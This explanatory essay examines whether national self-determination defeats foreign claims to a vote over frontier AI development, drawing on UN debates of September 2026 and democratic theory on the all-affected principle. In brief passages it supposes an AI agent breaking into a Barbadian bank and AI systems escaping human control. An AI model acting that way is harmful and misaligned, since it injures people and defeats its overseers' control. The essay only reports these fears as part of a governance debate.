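# National self-determination as a defence against outsiders' claims over AI development

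## What self-determination means and why it is invoked over AI

National self-determination is a people's right to choose its own institutions and policies free from rule by others. The idea spread with nineteenth-century nationalism, Woodrow Wilson made it a slogan of the peace after the First World War, and the movements that ended colonial rule after 1945 firmly established it in international law. Governments now invoke it in arguments about artificial intelligence. A few countries host the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a serious failure in one of those systems could injure people on the other side of the world. Some of those people, and their governments, want a say in the work, meaning real influence over decisions, such as a vote or a veto. One reply is that a people may choose its own technological path and owes no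 part in that choice to outsiders, meaning any person, people or state that does not belong to the country where a company develops the system.

### The United Nations, 21 to 24 September 2026

World leaders argued over that reply, mostly without naming it, at the opening debate of the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations raised it.

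Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had given his reasons for concern a few days before. If the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they made, he remarked in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), governments would have stepped in. On 21 September he and Alexander Stubb, the President of the Republic of Finland, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is a short text with three demands:

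- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in every region can obtain scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability.

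This is mild, since "explore creating" commits nobody and the signatories never ask for the power to stop a foreign company's project. The word "mandatory" stands out because a company cannot make a test mandatory for itself in any strong sense. That takes a legislature, and for most of the leading developers the legislature with the most direct authority is in Washington or Beijing. So even the demand addressed to companies depends on governments that did not sign.

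Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In the accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb named three ways to deal with AI (compete, cooperate or withdraw) and called cooperation the right one.

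The United States and China were missing from the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out the next day that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing too. But absence from the list is poor evidence of opposition. Britain's prime minister promised that same week to broker a global AI agreement, and France convened and chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September.

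US President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global structures. China, the other country with a leading AI industry, called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

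The clearest claim to a say in how AI is governed came on 24 September from Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people. Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the Assembly that AI is "a technology that will affect every State" and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) presents her words alongside those of governments with other concerns, including India, whose foreign minister spoke of each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. Unlike Norway's Støre and Finland's Stubb, who argued from AI's dangers, Mottley based her claim on any effect AI has. By her reasoning, even a perfectly safe system would give every country a claim to help write the rules if it rearranged every country's economy.

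### Who builds frontier AI, and what outsiders fear

AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. The Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as the two AI superpowers, and Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose heads addressed the Security Council in person, are both American. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

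Outsiders fear that people will misuse AI and that developers will lose control of a system that acts on its own. On misuse, France told the Security Council that AI makes expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including for people who mean harm. On loss of control, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that AI could endanger all of humanity if managed poorly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both men asked the Council for safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the same meeting of a danger that "none can contain alone".

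None of these speakers quantified the danger, and an executive who asks for rules may also have commercial reasons to want them. But a defender of self-determination can make the case without settling how large the risk is, because the case is about who decides, and a people can claim the right to decide about something dangerous.

### The right in law and as an ideal

The most important legal texts on self-determination are the UN Charter and two human rights treaties. Article 1(2) of the 1945 Charter lists among the UN's purposes friendly relations among nations based on "equal rights and self-determination of peoples", but the drafters did not define the phrase. In 1966 the General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which share an identical Article 1. Under it, all peoples have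 the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The article's second paragraph lets peoples dispose freely of their natural wealth and resources, subject to their obligations under international law, and its third requires the states that join to promote and respect the right of self-determination. The United States ratified the first covenant in 1992 and China ratified the second in 2001, so the same article binds both of the main AI powers through different treaties.

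The words about economic development are the most natural basis for applying the article to AI, since a country that builds an AI industry is clearly pursuing its economic development. But the article was a response to colonial rule, and a foreign prime minister asking for independent testing is quite different from a colonial governor. The article also does not address what a people may do to others while pursuing its development. And the right belongs to *all* peoples, including those who live with the consequences of someone else's choice.

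The texts also do not settle who counts as a people. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in the 1950s that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". This is less of a problem for AI than for secession, because nobody seriously disputes that Americans or Chinese citizens form some kind of political community. It becomes harder when the claimant is humanity as a whole, which lacks the right sort of shared institutions.

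As a moral ideal, self-determination resembles a person's freedom to run their own life. People who live under common institutions have a reason to want to shape those institutions themselves, even when an outside expert would do the job better. The ideal therefore includes a right to make mistakes. Kratsios offered allies at the Security Council a different argument, that they would share in the benefits of American technology. That argument fails if the benefits do not arrive, whereas a claim of self-determination would still hold.

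The comparison with a person also shows the limits of the ideal. Personal freedom is strongest for self-regarding choices, whose significant harms and risks fall on those who make them. Neighbours have no standing to object if an adult takes up free climbing, but they do if the climber stores explosives in a shared building. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether frontier AI is more like the climbing or the explosives.

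### Peoples, states, governments and companies

Speakers discussing AI often fail to distinguish between peoples, states, governments and companies. The right of self-determination belongs to a people, which is a group that governs itself, or claims to, through shared institutions. The state is the legal body that acts for the people abroad. It has sovereignty, which is legal authority over a territory and independence from other states. A government is whoever currently runs the state, with or without the people's consent. A company answers to its owners and to the law, and has neither sovereignty nor a right of self-determination.

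On 23 September, the heads of two American companies asked the Security Council for safeguards on their own products, but the American government's representative, Kratsios, told the same Council not to build new structures for the purpose. The closest the American people had come to deciding the question was electing the president who sent him. In Bridgetown, Guterres said that power was moving away from states altogether, to "a small number of companies and persons". If he is right, foreign control over a developer may take less from the people of the host country than it first appears, because they had little control to begin with.

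The word "sovereignty" causes a separate confusion. Many governments use it for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it uses, including the chips, data and models. This differs from immunity to foreign claims over what a country builds, and governments often want one without the other. Norway, for example, wants more control over its own systems but also wants common limits on everyone's. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Norway's minister announced that frontier AI safety would be the country's main priority as chair of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, and that the region's ministers adopted a statement on digital sovereignty that addressed their overreliance on a few providers.

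American officials have taken roughly the reverse position. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected global governance of AI in a June 2026 speech and discouraged other countries from trying to own every layer of the technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" as a better aim, meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. So a speaker's use of the word "sovereignty" is not enough to show which side of the present question they are on.

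### What outsiders might want

Outsiders ask for different things, and self-determination is a much better answer to some of them than to others.

The least outsiders can ask for is consideration, meaning that whoever decides should weigh the effects on foreigners. An American regulator could do this without hearing from any foreigner. Self-determination is not a good reason to refuse this, because a people that takes foreign lives into account in its own decisions is still governing itself.

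Consultation is a stronger demand. Those who decide must hear outsiders first, and perhaps give them reasons afterwards, but they keep the decision. Much of the UN's work on AI is of this kind. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. When Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", he more or less accepted consultation and opposed going further. Self-determination is a weak defence against consultation, but not a useless one, because a duty to consult some 190 governments before every release could delay a developer so long that it worked as a veto.

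The defence is aimed at claims to a vote or a veto, because either would let outsiders decide what a people does against that people's will. It is unclear whether Mottley's sentence makes such a claim, since an "opportunity to shape" the rules might mean a binding vote or only a part in discussions while others draft them. A state that agrees by treaty to limit its AI industry has exercised its self-determination, not surrendered it. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal of this kind between the United States and China on AI incidents. The defence therefore applies to claims that outsiders are *entitled* to a say, but not to a say that a people freely grants.

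Finally, outsiders may want only to escape harm, whoever makes the decisions. A developer could meet that demand without consulting anyone, and could violate it even with a world assembly's approval. allAfrica reported that in Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to hold a "kill switch" to shut the company's models out of the country in an emergency. Payment would repair a harm and the switch would give Barbados control over AI it had bought, but neither would give it a vote on what the company builds next.

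Self-determination is weakest as a defence against this last claim, since hardly anyone thinks that governing oneself includes a right to injure foreigners. But the claim is hard to separate from the demand for a vote. When a harm is only possible but might be irreversible, someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and compensation afterwards may be worth nothing. Outsiders who began by asking for safety then have a reason to ask who makes that judgement.

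### The defence in premises

The speeches of September 2026 supply pieces of the defence. Put together in its strongest plausible form, it runs as follows.

1. Every people has a right to choose its own institutions and policies free from rule by others.
2. That right covers the development of frontier AI on the people's territory: whether it goes ahead, how fast, and with what safeguards.
3. The decisions that the country's government and its private companies take about frontier AI count as the people's own choice.
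4. An outsider with a vote or veto over those decisions, which the people had not granted, would to that extent rule the people.
5. The harms and risks that the development brings to outsiders do not entitle them to a vote or veto, whether because these are too small, because outsiders impose comparable risks in return, or because outsiders have adequate protection by other means.
6. Therefore outsiders have no right to a say over the development of frontier AI in that country.

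Some defenders argue further that outsiders may not use any kind of pressure, from market rules to armed force, to gain influence they have no right to. This claim needs a further premise, because people with no right to a say in a decision may still be entitled to use some kinds of pressure to influence it. For example, a neighbour with no vote in a household may still refuse to do business with it.

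## The claim that everyone affected should have a say

A democracy cannot settle by vote who may vote. Suppose a town holds a ballot on whether an outlying village belongs to it. Somebody must first decide whether the villagers may take part, and if the town holds another ballot on that, somebody must decide who may vote in that one too. The American political scientist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. He took it to show a limit of democracy, because a democratic procedure needs a group of voters before it can begin.

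Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, disputes that conclusion by separating democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal of who ought to share power. The method can't be used until the voters have been identified, but someone who holds the ideal can use it to work out who should vote without holding a ballot first.

The all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, is a leading answer to the question of who should belong to an electorate. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) notes that most scholars refuse to simply accept whatever electorate history has produced, because if any electorate is as democratic as any other, then Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, could pass for a democracy.

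The idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is old. Archon Fung and Sean Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, cite a maxim from the Roman emperor Justinian's code that what touches all must have the approval of all. They credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Dahl also saw that it could give foreigners a claim to vote. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

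### Why "everyone affected" comes close to everyone

Goodin began with the usual basis for an electorate, a shared territory or history. People who live close together tend to affect one another's lives, which is a good reason for them to decide things together. But that reason rests on their interlocking interests, and interests also cross borders. A government's fishing quota binds only its own fleet, but it changes what foreign boats can catch.

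The natural reading of the principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision *actually* affects, and Goodin argued that this reading is circular. Suppose a country votes on whether to license a dangerous AI system. If it votes no, foreigners stay as they were and only citizens needed a vote, but if it votes yes, the whole world is affected and everyone should have voted. Nobody can identify the right voters until the vote is over, and the result may depend on who voted. David Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected" reading against this charge, so the point remains in dispute.

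Goodin proposed including everyone *possibly* affected, meaning anyone whose position would change under any outcome the vote could produce. This removes the circularity but enlarges the electorate in two ways. Everyone whom a licence might harm gets a vote, whatever the result. Somebody also chooses which options go on the ballot, so a parliament voting on school budgets could have been voting on a war instead. Once such unlisted options count, almost anyone might be affected by almost any meeting of any parliament. Goodin wrote that the ideal, followed through, means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepted that this could not happen and proposed, as a fallback, that international law compensate people for the effects of decisions in which they had no vote.

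Critics often treat that expansion as a reason to drop the principle. It is less damaging to the claim about frontier AI, because that claim concerns an option actually under consideration, not a hypothetical one. If a system could cause a worldwide disaster, everyone is possibly affected.

Foreigners could also have a vote on AI without having one on schools. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide up subjects. The chapter also lists four features that make an interaction matter enough to share decisions about it: frequency, range, depth and certainty. Foreigners' everyday dealings with American AI services are frequent and wide-ranging. A catastrophe would be as deep as an interaction can get, but it is neither frequent nor certain. Goodin accepts that a single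 unlikely encounter can outweigh many routine ones (his example is a patient's oncologist). Even so, Mottley's claim for Barbados, which is based on any effect AI has, fits his test at least as well as claims based on catastrophe alone.

### The biggest gun in the world

Fung and Gray open their volume of essays on the principle with a story from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire builds an enormous gun in Texas and fires sulfur into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Some places get a milder climate or escape the rising sea, while others get worse storms. Texas leaves him alone because its politics are libertarian, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Foreign governments send spies, and one eventually sends soldiers.

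Fung and Gray then alter the story. Suppose the United States were well governed, and its people judged that they would gain from the project and fully supported it. This removes the easy diagnosis that the trouble is bad government in Texas or Washington. The gun would now be an exercise of national self-determination, and people abroad who faced worse storms would still have no democratic way to influence it. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

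1. Someone does something at home that the law there allows.
2. The act changes conditions for people everywhere, and some of them lose by it.
3. Those people cannot keep the effects out.
4. No institution gives them influence over the act.
5. Everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so they should have such influence.

### From sulfur to frontier AI

The opening step carries over with little change, since a company training a frontier system in California is acting lawfully on its home territory.

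Foreigners also lack influence over AI development, but so do the developers' fellow citizens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, found that people affected by AI were the most vulnerable to its risks and had little power to reduce them. On a five-point scale of responsibility for dealing with each risk, the experts typically gave affected people 2 or 3 and the developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5. A column in South Africa's Daily Maverick quotes a podcast guest's complaint that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". If the complaint is accurate, Americans as well as South Africans have a grievance against the companies.

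The cases differ more in their effects. Sulfur in the atmosphere certainly changes the weather, so some people really do lose. The worst outcomes of AI may never happen, so a claim based on them needs Goodin's "possibly affected" reading. In Fung and Gray's altered story, the people at home come out ahead, whereas an AI system that escaped control could kill them too. One version of the principle gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Under that version, the host country might deserve a larger share of the decision, though not all of it, because its people hold more of the jobs and profits.

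Outsiders also have some ability to keep AI out, whereas sulfur reaches people without their installing anything. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on everyone who builds or uses frontier systems to name the person able to stop them. It expects any harm to land first where organisations put the systems to work, and mentions a hospital in Manchester and a factory in Gothenburg. A hospital can decline to buy an AI system, but that gives no protection against a pathogen that somebody abroad designed with AI's help, or against an agent that breaks in over the internet. The comparison with the gun is therefore closest for misuse and loss of control, and weaker for harm from ordinary adoption.

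Several companies in at least two countries are building frontier AI, and stopping one of them might change very little. The political theorist Clarissa Rile Hayward, in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), describes a similar difficulty in Detroit, where racial segregation in schools arose partly from the uncoordinated choices of parents, home buyers and officials. It was hard to find the decision on which the excluded should have voted. Hayward concludes that the all-affected principle should apply to relations of power as well as to separate decisions. If competition sets the pace of AI development, a vote on a single release would give outsiders little influence over that pace. They would need a say over the competition itself, and therefore over several peoples at once, which is a much larger demand.

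Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that including everyone is becoming more practical, because the infrastructure already exists to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. But a company could still ignore the answers. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes further, proposing collective ownership of data and oversight by stakeholders. It draws on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which ranks asking people for their opinion well below letting them share control.

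### Abizadeh's global public

Under the arguments so far, each people still governs itself, but foreigners get a say in some of its decisions. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh asks in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) whether a people has a right to decide alone in the first place.

In his work on immigration, Abizadeh argues that democrats believe a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that this requires giving them a real part in the decision. Border guards, fences and deportations coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so he concludes that foreigners have a claim to take part in making border policy.

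An obvious objection is that democracy means rule by a particular people, so only its members are entitled to a say. Abizadeh answers that a people cannot justify its own boundary democratically, because any vote on the boundary would already assume who may vote (Whelan's regress). Drawing the boundary also exercises power over the people it excludes, which Abizadeh calls the externality problem. He infers that the public to whom democrats owe justification has no boundary in principle, and that each people's self-determination is "derivative of the self-determination of the 'global demos' as a whole" (*demos* is Greek for a self-governing people). In *On the Demos and its Kin*, Abizadeh (2012) argues that nationality cannot provide the boundary either, because nationalists cannot fix the limits of a shared culture before politics begins and end up relying on ethnic descent.

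If Abizadeh is right, the first premise of the self-determination defence is in doubt. Americans and Chinese citizens would govern their AI industries by delegation from humanity, which could keep some of the power. Abizadeh expects a good deal of delegation. One reason he considers is subsidiarity, the idea that the smallest political unit able to control a matter effectively should have charge of it. Subsidiarity favours national control of a single frontier AI laboratory, since the United States can control an American laboratory and Barbados cannot. But it favours international control of a race between laboratories in two countries, because no single country can control that.

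However, the argument does not show that the rightful public is everyone. A people cannot make its own boundary legitimate by voting on it, but the boundary might have some other justification, such as the institutions that the people inside have built together. Abizadeh also concedes that no global public exists as an organised body, and treats it as a standard for judging existing institutions. Most importantly for AI, he argues from coercion and deliberately does without the all-affected principle, though he does not reject it. A company that trains a model in California is not using or threatening force against anyone in Nairobi. His argument therefore casts doubt on a people's right to decide alone, but it does not give foreigners a vote on AI.

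### Affected or subjected

The narrower rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, on which a state owes a say only to the people it subjects to its power. It is appealing because giving someone orders seems to need a justification that merely affecting them does not. It also suits the defence, since the US government gives no orders to a Kenyan who might suffer from an American AI failure. But it has the odd result that a government that left its AI companies entirely alone would subject nobody to its power in the matter, and so would owe nobody a say, however great the danger. It would also give a great many foreigners a vote on some laws, since, as Goodin points out, states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties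 even in the best account of subjection, and suggest treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected one. A defender who relies on subjection has to explain why a foreign law against counterfeiting gives someone a claim to vote when a foreign decision that could kill them does not.

### Deciding or being protected

Hardly anyone thinks that being affected by a decision always entitles a person to vote on it. In Robert Nozick's example, a woman's rejected suitors get no vote on whom she marries. A risk to life is far more serious than a disappointment in love, but that could support a claim to protection just as well as a claim to decide. The philosopher Anna Stilz suspects that many people who are said to be denied a say are really being denied basic rights. Kit Wellman, whom Hayward cites, accepts that people have duties to those they affect abroad, but thinks they can fulfil these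 duties without giving those affected a political voice.

Some arguments about AI likewise go no further than protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) holds that human rights law already obliges states to protect people outside their territory from threats to life that arise within it, including threats from AI. That duty would protect those people without giving them a vote. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used there, partly because advanced AI may be a global technology that cannot be divided up by country. But Gabriel proposes building AI around principles with worldwide support, such as human rights, which developers could do without holding a world vote.

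A vote would not guarantee safety either. Joseph Carens, in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration* (2024), separates who may decide from which decisions are acceptable, and observes that an electorate with all the right members can still act unjustly. In a ballot of eight billion people, Barbados would have fewer than one vote in 26,000. If most of the world wanted faster progress, Barbadians could lose the vote and bear the risk anyway. A veto for every country would protect them better, but it would let any of some 190 governments block work that all the others wanted.

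The case for giving outsiders a say has to rest on what protecting them from harm leaves out. Mark Warren writes in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) that people in one political community can experience a decision made democratically in another as domination. Protection also depends on someone's judgement of how much risk is acceptable, and a host country that receives most of the benefits has a reason to accept more risk.

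That is a strong reason not to leave the judgement to the host country alone, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone exposed, because an independent body with the power to enforce strict limits might judge well on their behalf. If it did, they would be about as safe as anyone could make them, and their only remaining complaint would be that others had chosen the risk for them. To defeat the defence, a believer in the all-affected principle has to show that this complaint alone justifies a vote or a veto.

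## The liberal case for letting each people decide

Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that being affected by a decision, however deeply, does not give a person a right to help make it. If she is right, outsiders cannot claim a vote merely because somebody else chose the risk for them. Her position belongs to liberal nationalism, the view that national self-government has moral value within limits set by everyone's basic rights. She doubts, however, that a shared language or culture makes a group a people.

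Stilz takes the all-affected principle to require a vote or some other direct influence. She thinks consideration and consultation alone would not be distinctively democratic, since a kindly monarch could offer both and keep all the power. She agrees that problems such as climate change and refugee crises need global regulation, but disputes that everyone these problems affect should therefore have a vote.

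### From a marriage to a school language

Stilz's argument begins with an example from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which several suitors want to marry the same woman. Giving them a vote on whom she marries would be absurd, even though her choice changes their lives. Limiting votes to people whose most serious interests are affected doesn't remove the absurdity, because marrying the person one loves is a serious interest. Weighting votes by what each person has at stake would give the woman the largest share, but Stilz doubts that the suitors should get any share. The decision is the woman's, although she owes them some tact.

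Carens accepts that conclusion but thinks the example hides how little freedom the woman had. When Nozick wrote, the law did not let her marry another woman, and staying single carried legal and social penalties. Other people had restricted her options before anyone proposed. So it is not enough to show that somebody has a right to decide, because the rules that set the options may be unjust.

Stilz extends the point to organisations. Harvard turned away 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If those applicants had been able to vote on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves, and the university could hardly have gone on teaching as before. Families are similar. Pensioners have an interest in a child's future earnings, since the child's taxes will help pay their pensions, but they get no say in whether the child learns the piano or computer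 programming. In each case justice limits the right to decide. Harvard may not reject people for their race, and parents may not leave a child without an education.

If a university can have such rights, Stilz sees no reason why a political community cannot. Suppose the Navajo Nation, a self-governing Native American people, is choosing whether its elementary schools will teach in English only or in Navajo. Textbook sellers may lose profits and English teachers may lose jobs, but she thinks the Navajo alone should choose. If she is right, we have to know which decisions belong to whom, and what justice forbids the decider to do, before we count the people affected. Once we know those things, we have little need for the all-affected principle.

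A critic could reply that everyone affected should decide which rights peoples have. Abizadeh's claim that each people's self-determination derives from that of humanity as a whole suggests this view. Stilz answers that no procedure has unlimited authority. If a world assembly voted to abolish the Navajo Nation's self-government and merge its members into a larger state against their will, they would have no reason to regard the vote as binding.

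The suitor, the applicant and the textbook seller in Stilz's examples all miss out on something they had no right to, but nobody poisons them or endangers their lives. An American AI company that takes business from a translation agency in Nairobi does roughly what the Navajo schools do to the textbook sellers, at least until the losses threaten people's subsistence. A company whose system might help somebody start an epidemic in Nairobi is different because it puts lives in danger. Stilz's examples therefore count against Mottley's broad claim that AI's effects on every state entitle every state to help shape the rules, but they barely weaken the narrower claim based on catastrophe.

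### Weighing interests and giving influence

To deal with serious harm, Stilz separates two things the all-affected principle might require. Substantive justification requires decision-makers to consider everyone's justice-related interests and aim for a fair balance among them. Procedural justification requires that everyone with such an interest at stake have institutional influence over the decision, such as a vote. Nearly every moral theory includes some form of the duty to weigh people's interests. The controversial step is to conclude that those people must also have influence.

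One argument for taking that step is that people with votes can protect themselves. Stilz tests it on a case from Goodin, in which factories in Peru emit pollution that blows into Bolivia. Many believers in the all-affected principle would set up a joint democratic body and give both populations a vote. But there are about 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians. If nearly all the Peruvians want the factories to keep running, because the industry is a national champion that supports many jobs, they will outvote the Bolivians and the pollution will continue. An international commission might treat the Bolivians more fairly. It could hear representatives of both sides and let them contest its rulings, without giving either side direct influence over the result.

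Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, reaches much the same view using the example of a job interview. A selection committee owes each candidate a fair hearing, but it would do its work worse if the candidates sat on it. Miller adds that bringing a minority into the electorate can backfire if the majority hardens its position when newcomers challenge it.

The Peruvian case does not transfer neatly to AI. Americans would make up about 4 per cent of a world electorate, so the outsiders exposed to an American company's risks would hugely outnumber the people hosting it and would not lose a vote for lack of numbers. Stilz's other worries apply better. She argues that voters produce fair results only if they know something about one another's interests and care about them, and she doubts that most people in the Netherlands know much about life in the Central African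 Republic, or vice versa. A world electorate might vote for recklessly fast development because it wanted cheap medicine, or for a ban that burdened Americans heavily and everyone else very little.

A vote might also matter apart from its results, because shutting people out of a decision can mark them as inferior even if the decision turns out well for them. Stilz calls this the public equality argument. She does not try to answer it, and says her chapter is therefore not a complete case against global democracy. This leaves a gap in the defence, since a Barbadian who is safe might still resent living under a risk that only Americans had standing to discuss.

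### A shared political will

Stilz answers the argument that a vote gives people control over the decisions that shape their lives. In a world democracy, each person would share power with some seven billion others. She compares this to a dinner at which the whole table votes on what each guest will eat. Guests who could have controlled their own meals by ordering alone would have almost no control over them.

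Stilz argues that citizens can be self-governing without individually controlling what their government does. Otherwise, nobody in a large country would be self-governing. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but she still prefers that they decide together by their usual procedure. She would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if the dean appointed the candidate she wanted. She has committed herself to a joint enterprise and to a way of running it, and a decision she voted against can still express that commitment. Citizens of a country have what she calls a *shared political will* when they intend to cooperate politically and accept common policies for doing so. A people is self-determining when its institutions reliably match that will and its members formed their views freely.

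On this account, voting cannot create self-determination where the shared will is missing. The Allies occupied Germany in 1945 after a just war. Stilz supposes that the United States had then annexed its occupation zone as a new state and held a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes. The Americans would have won because they outnumbered the Germans. She thinks the annexation would still have been illegitimate, because the vote presupposed a political community that the Germans had never agreed to join.

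Americans would be roughly in the Germans' position if a world assembly voted to take charge of their AI companies. But the Germans would have lost their whole political life as a separate people, whereas an assembly with power over frontier AI alone would leave Americans their constitution, courts, schools and taxes. The German case is therefore a strong argument against absorbing a people, but a much weaker one against a body that controls only frontier AI. Stilz herself accepts that peoples can be required to build global institutions where basic justice depends on their cooperation, as she thinks it does on climate change.

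Her account also has different implications for the two main AI powers. She argues that a people need not elect its rulers if it truly accepts them, as members of many churches accept their leaders. But this acceptance counts only if people have freedom of conscience, expression and association, and some means of withdrawing their acceptance. China's government, which censors political criticism, would struggle to meet these conditions. The American government meets them more easily, but that doesn't settle whether a private company's plans express any shared will.

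### Belonging, fit and trust

Other liberal defenders of national self-government start from different values, and each value covers AI to a different extent.

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) argue that most people grow up in an "encompassing group", whose culture shapes their lives, from careers to cooking. Members recognise one another as members, and belonging requires no achievement, although being a good Irishman, for example, takes effort. Because people's opportunities and self-respect depend on such groups, they have a strong interest in seeing the group prosper, and self-government often helps it to do so. This argument is instrumental, and Margalit and Raz deny that self-government has value in itself, since people can lead full political lives in a state that several nations share.

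The right they derive is to determine whether a territory will be an independent state. The decision belongs to the group, so it binds others even when it is a mistake. They attach several conditions. The group must act to secure its prosperity and self-respect, which is why Katanga, a mineral-rich province that tried to leave the Congo in 1960, could not invoke the right just to keep its uranium mines. The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights. And somebody must take measures to prevent grave damage to other countries, for instance by demilitarising a border region.

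This argument protects AI development less than a defender might hope. Americans could accept an outside limit on dangerous training runs and still keep their language, holidays and literature. If AI will soon reshape every culture, a people may need to control it to keep its way of life, but that reasoning supports peoples who use foreign systems and build none at least as well as it supports Americans.

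The political theorist Michael Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, bases the case on foreigners' limited knowledge of other communities. He considers a government legitimate when it fits its community, meaning that it represents the community's political life. Outsiders have not lived through the history behind that fit, so they should normally presume that it exists and leave any revolution to the citizens. Walzer imagines an Algerian revolution that promises democracy but ends in a repressive religious dictatorship with deep local roots. In his example, the Swedish government has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into contented social democrats if added to their water. Walzer admires Swedish social democracy but is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He would drop the presumption of fit only in extreme cases, such as massacre, enslavement or an active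 war of national liberation.

Walzer was writing about military intervention, and he did not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. His reasoning also concerns how a people governs itself. Foreigners' ignorance of a country's history is a good reason to keep Swedes from writing Algeria's constitution, but a poor reason to keep a Swedish engineer from testing an American AI model, since the engineer needs to understand only the model. Walzer differs from Stilz over China. He presumes that foreigners should treat the Chinese government as representing its people unless the lack of fit is glaring, whereas Stilz would ask whether the people accept it freely.

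Miller and Sarah Song argue that democracy needs a bounded citizenry. Miller points out that when the same people vote on many subjects over many years, those who lose one vote can expect to win others fairly often, provided that no fixed majority wins everything. Solidarity also helps. People obey laws they dislike because they expect their opponents to do the same, and majorities who care about their fellow citizens avoid policies that minorities would find intolerable.

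Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory: why the demos should be bounded by the state*, adds that equal votes are worth little without roughly equal chances to use them. Those chances depend on money, information and motivation, and it is mainly states that provide public services and tax the rich to pay for them. Under the all-affected principle, each decision would have a new electorate. Its members would have no history of trusting one another, and their representatives would hardly know whom they answered to.

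The evidence on size is weaker than the theory. Song cites research showing that turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, but the same research finds that the real difference is between very small countries and all others, so it does not support making decisions in a country as large as the United States rather than globally. The link between nationality and trust is also disputed. *National identity political trust and the public realm* (2009) finds that all four accounts of democratic trust it examines fail, and concludes that people who share a national identity still have to negotiate trust among themselves. Song's argument largely withstands this criticism because it relies on shared institutions and does not require a shared nationality.

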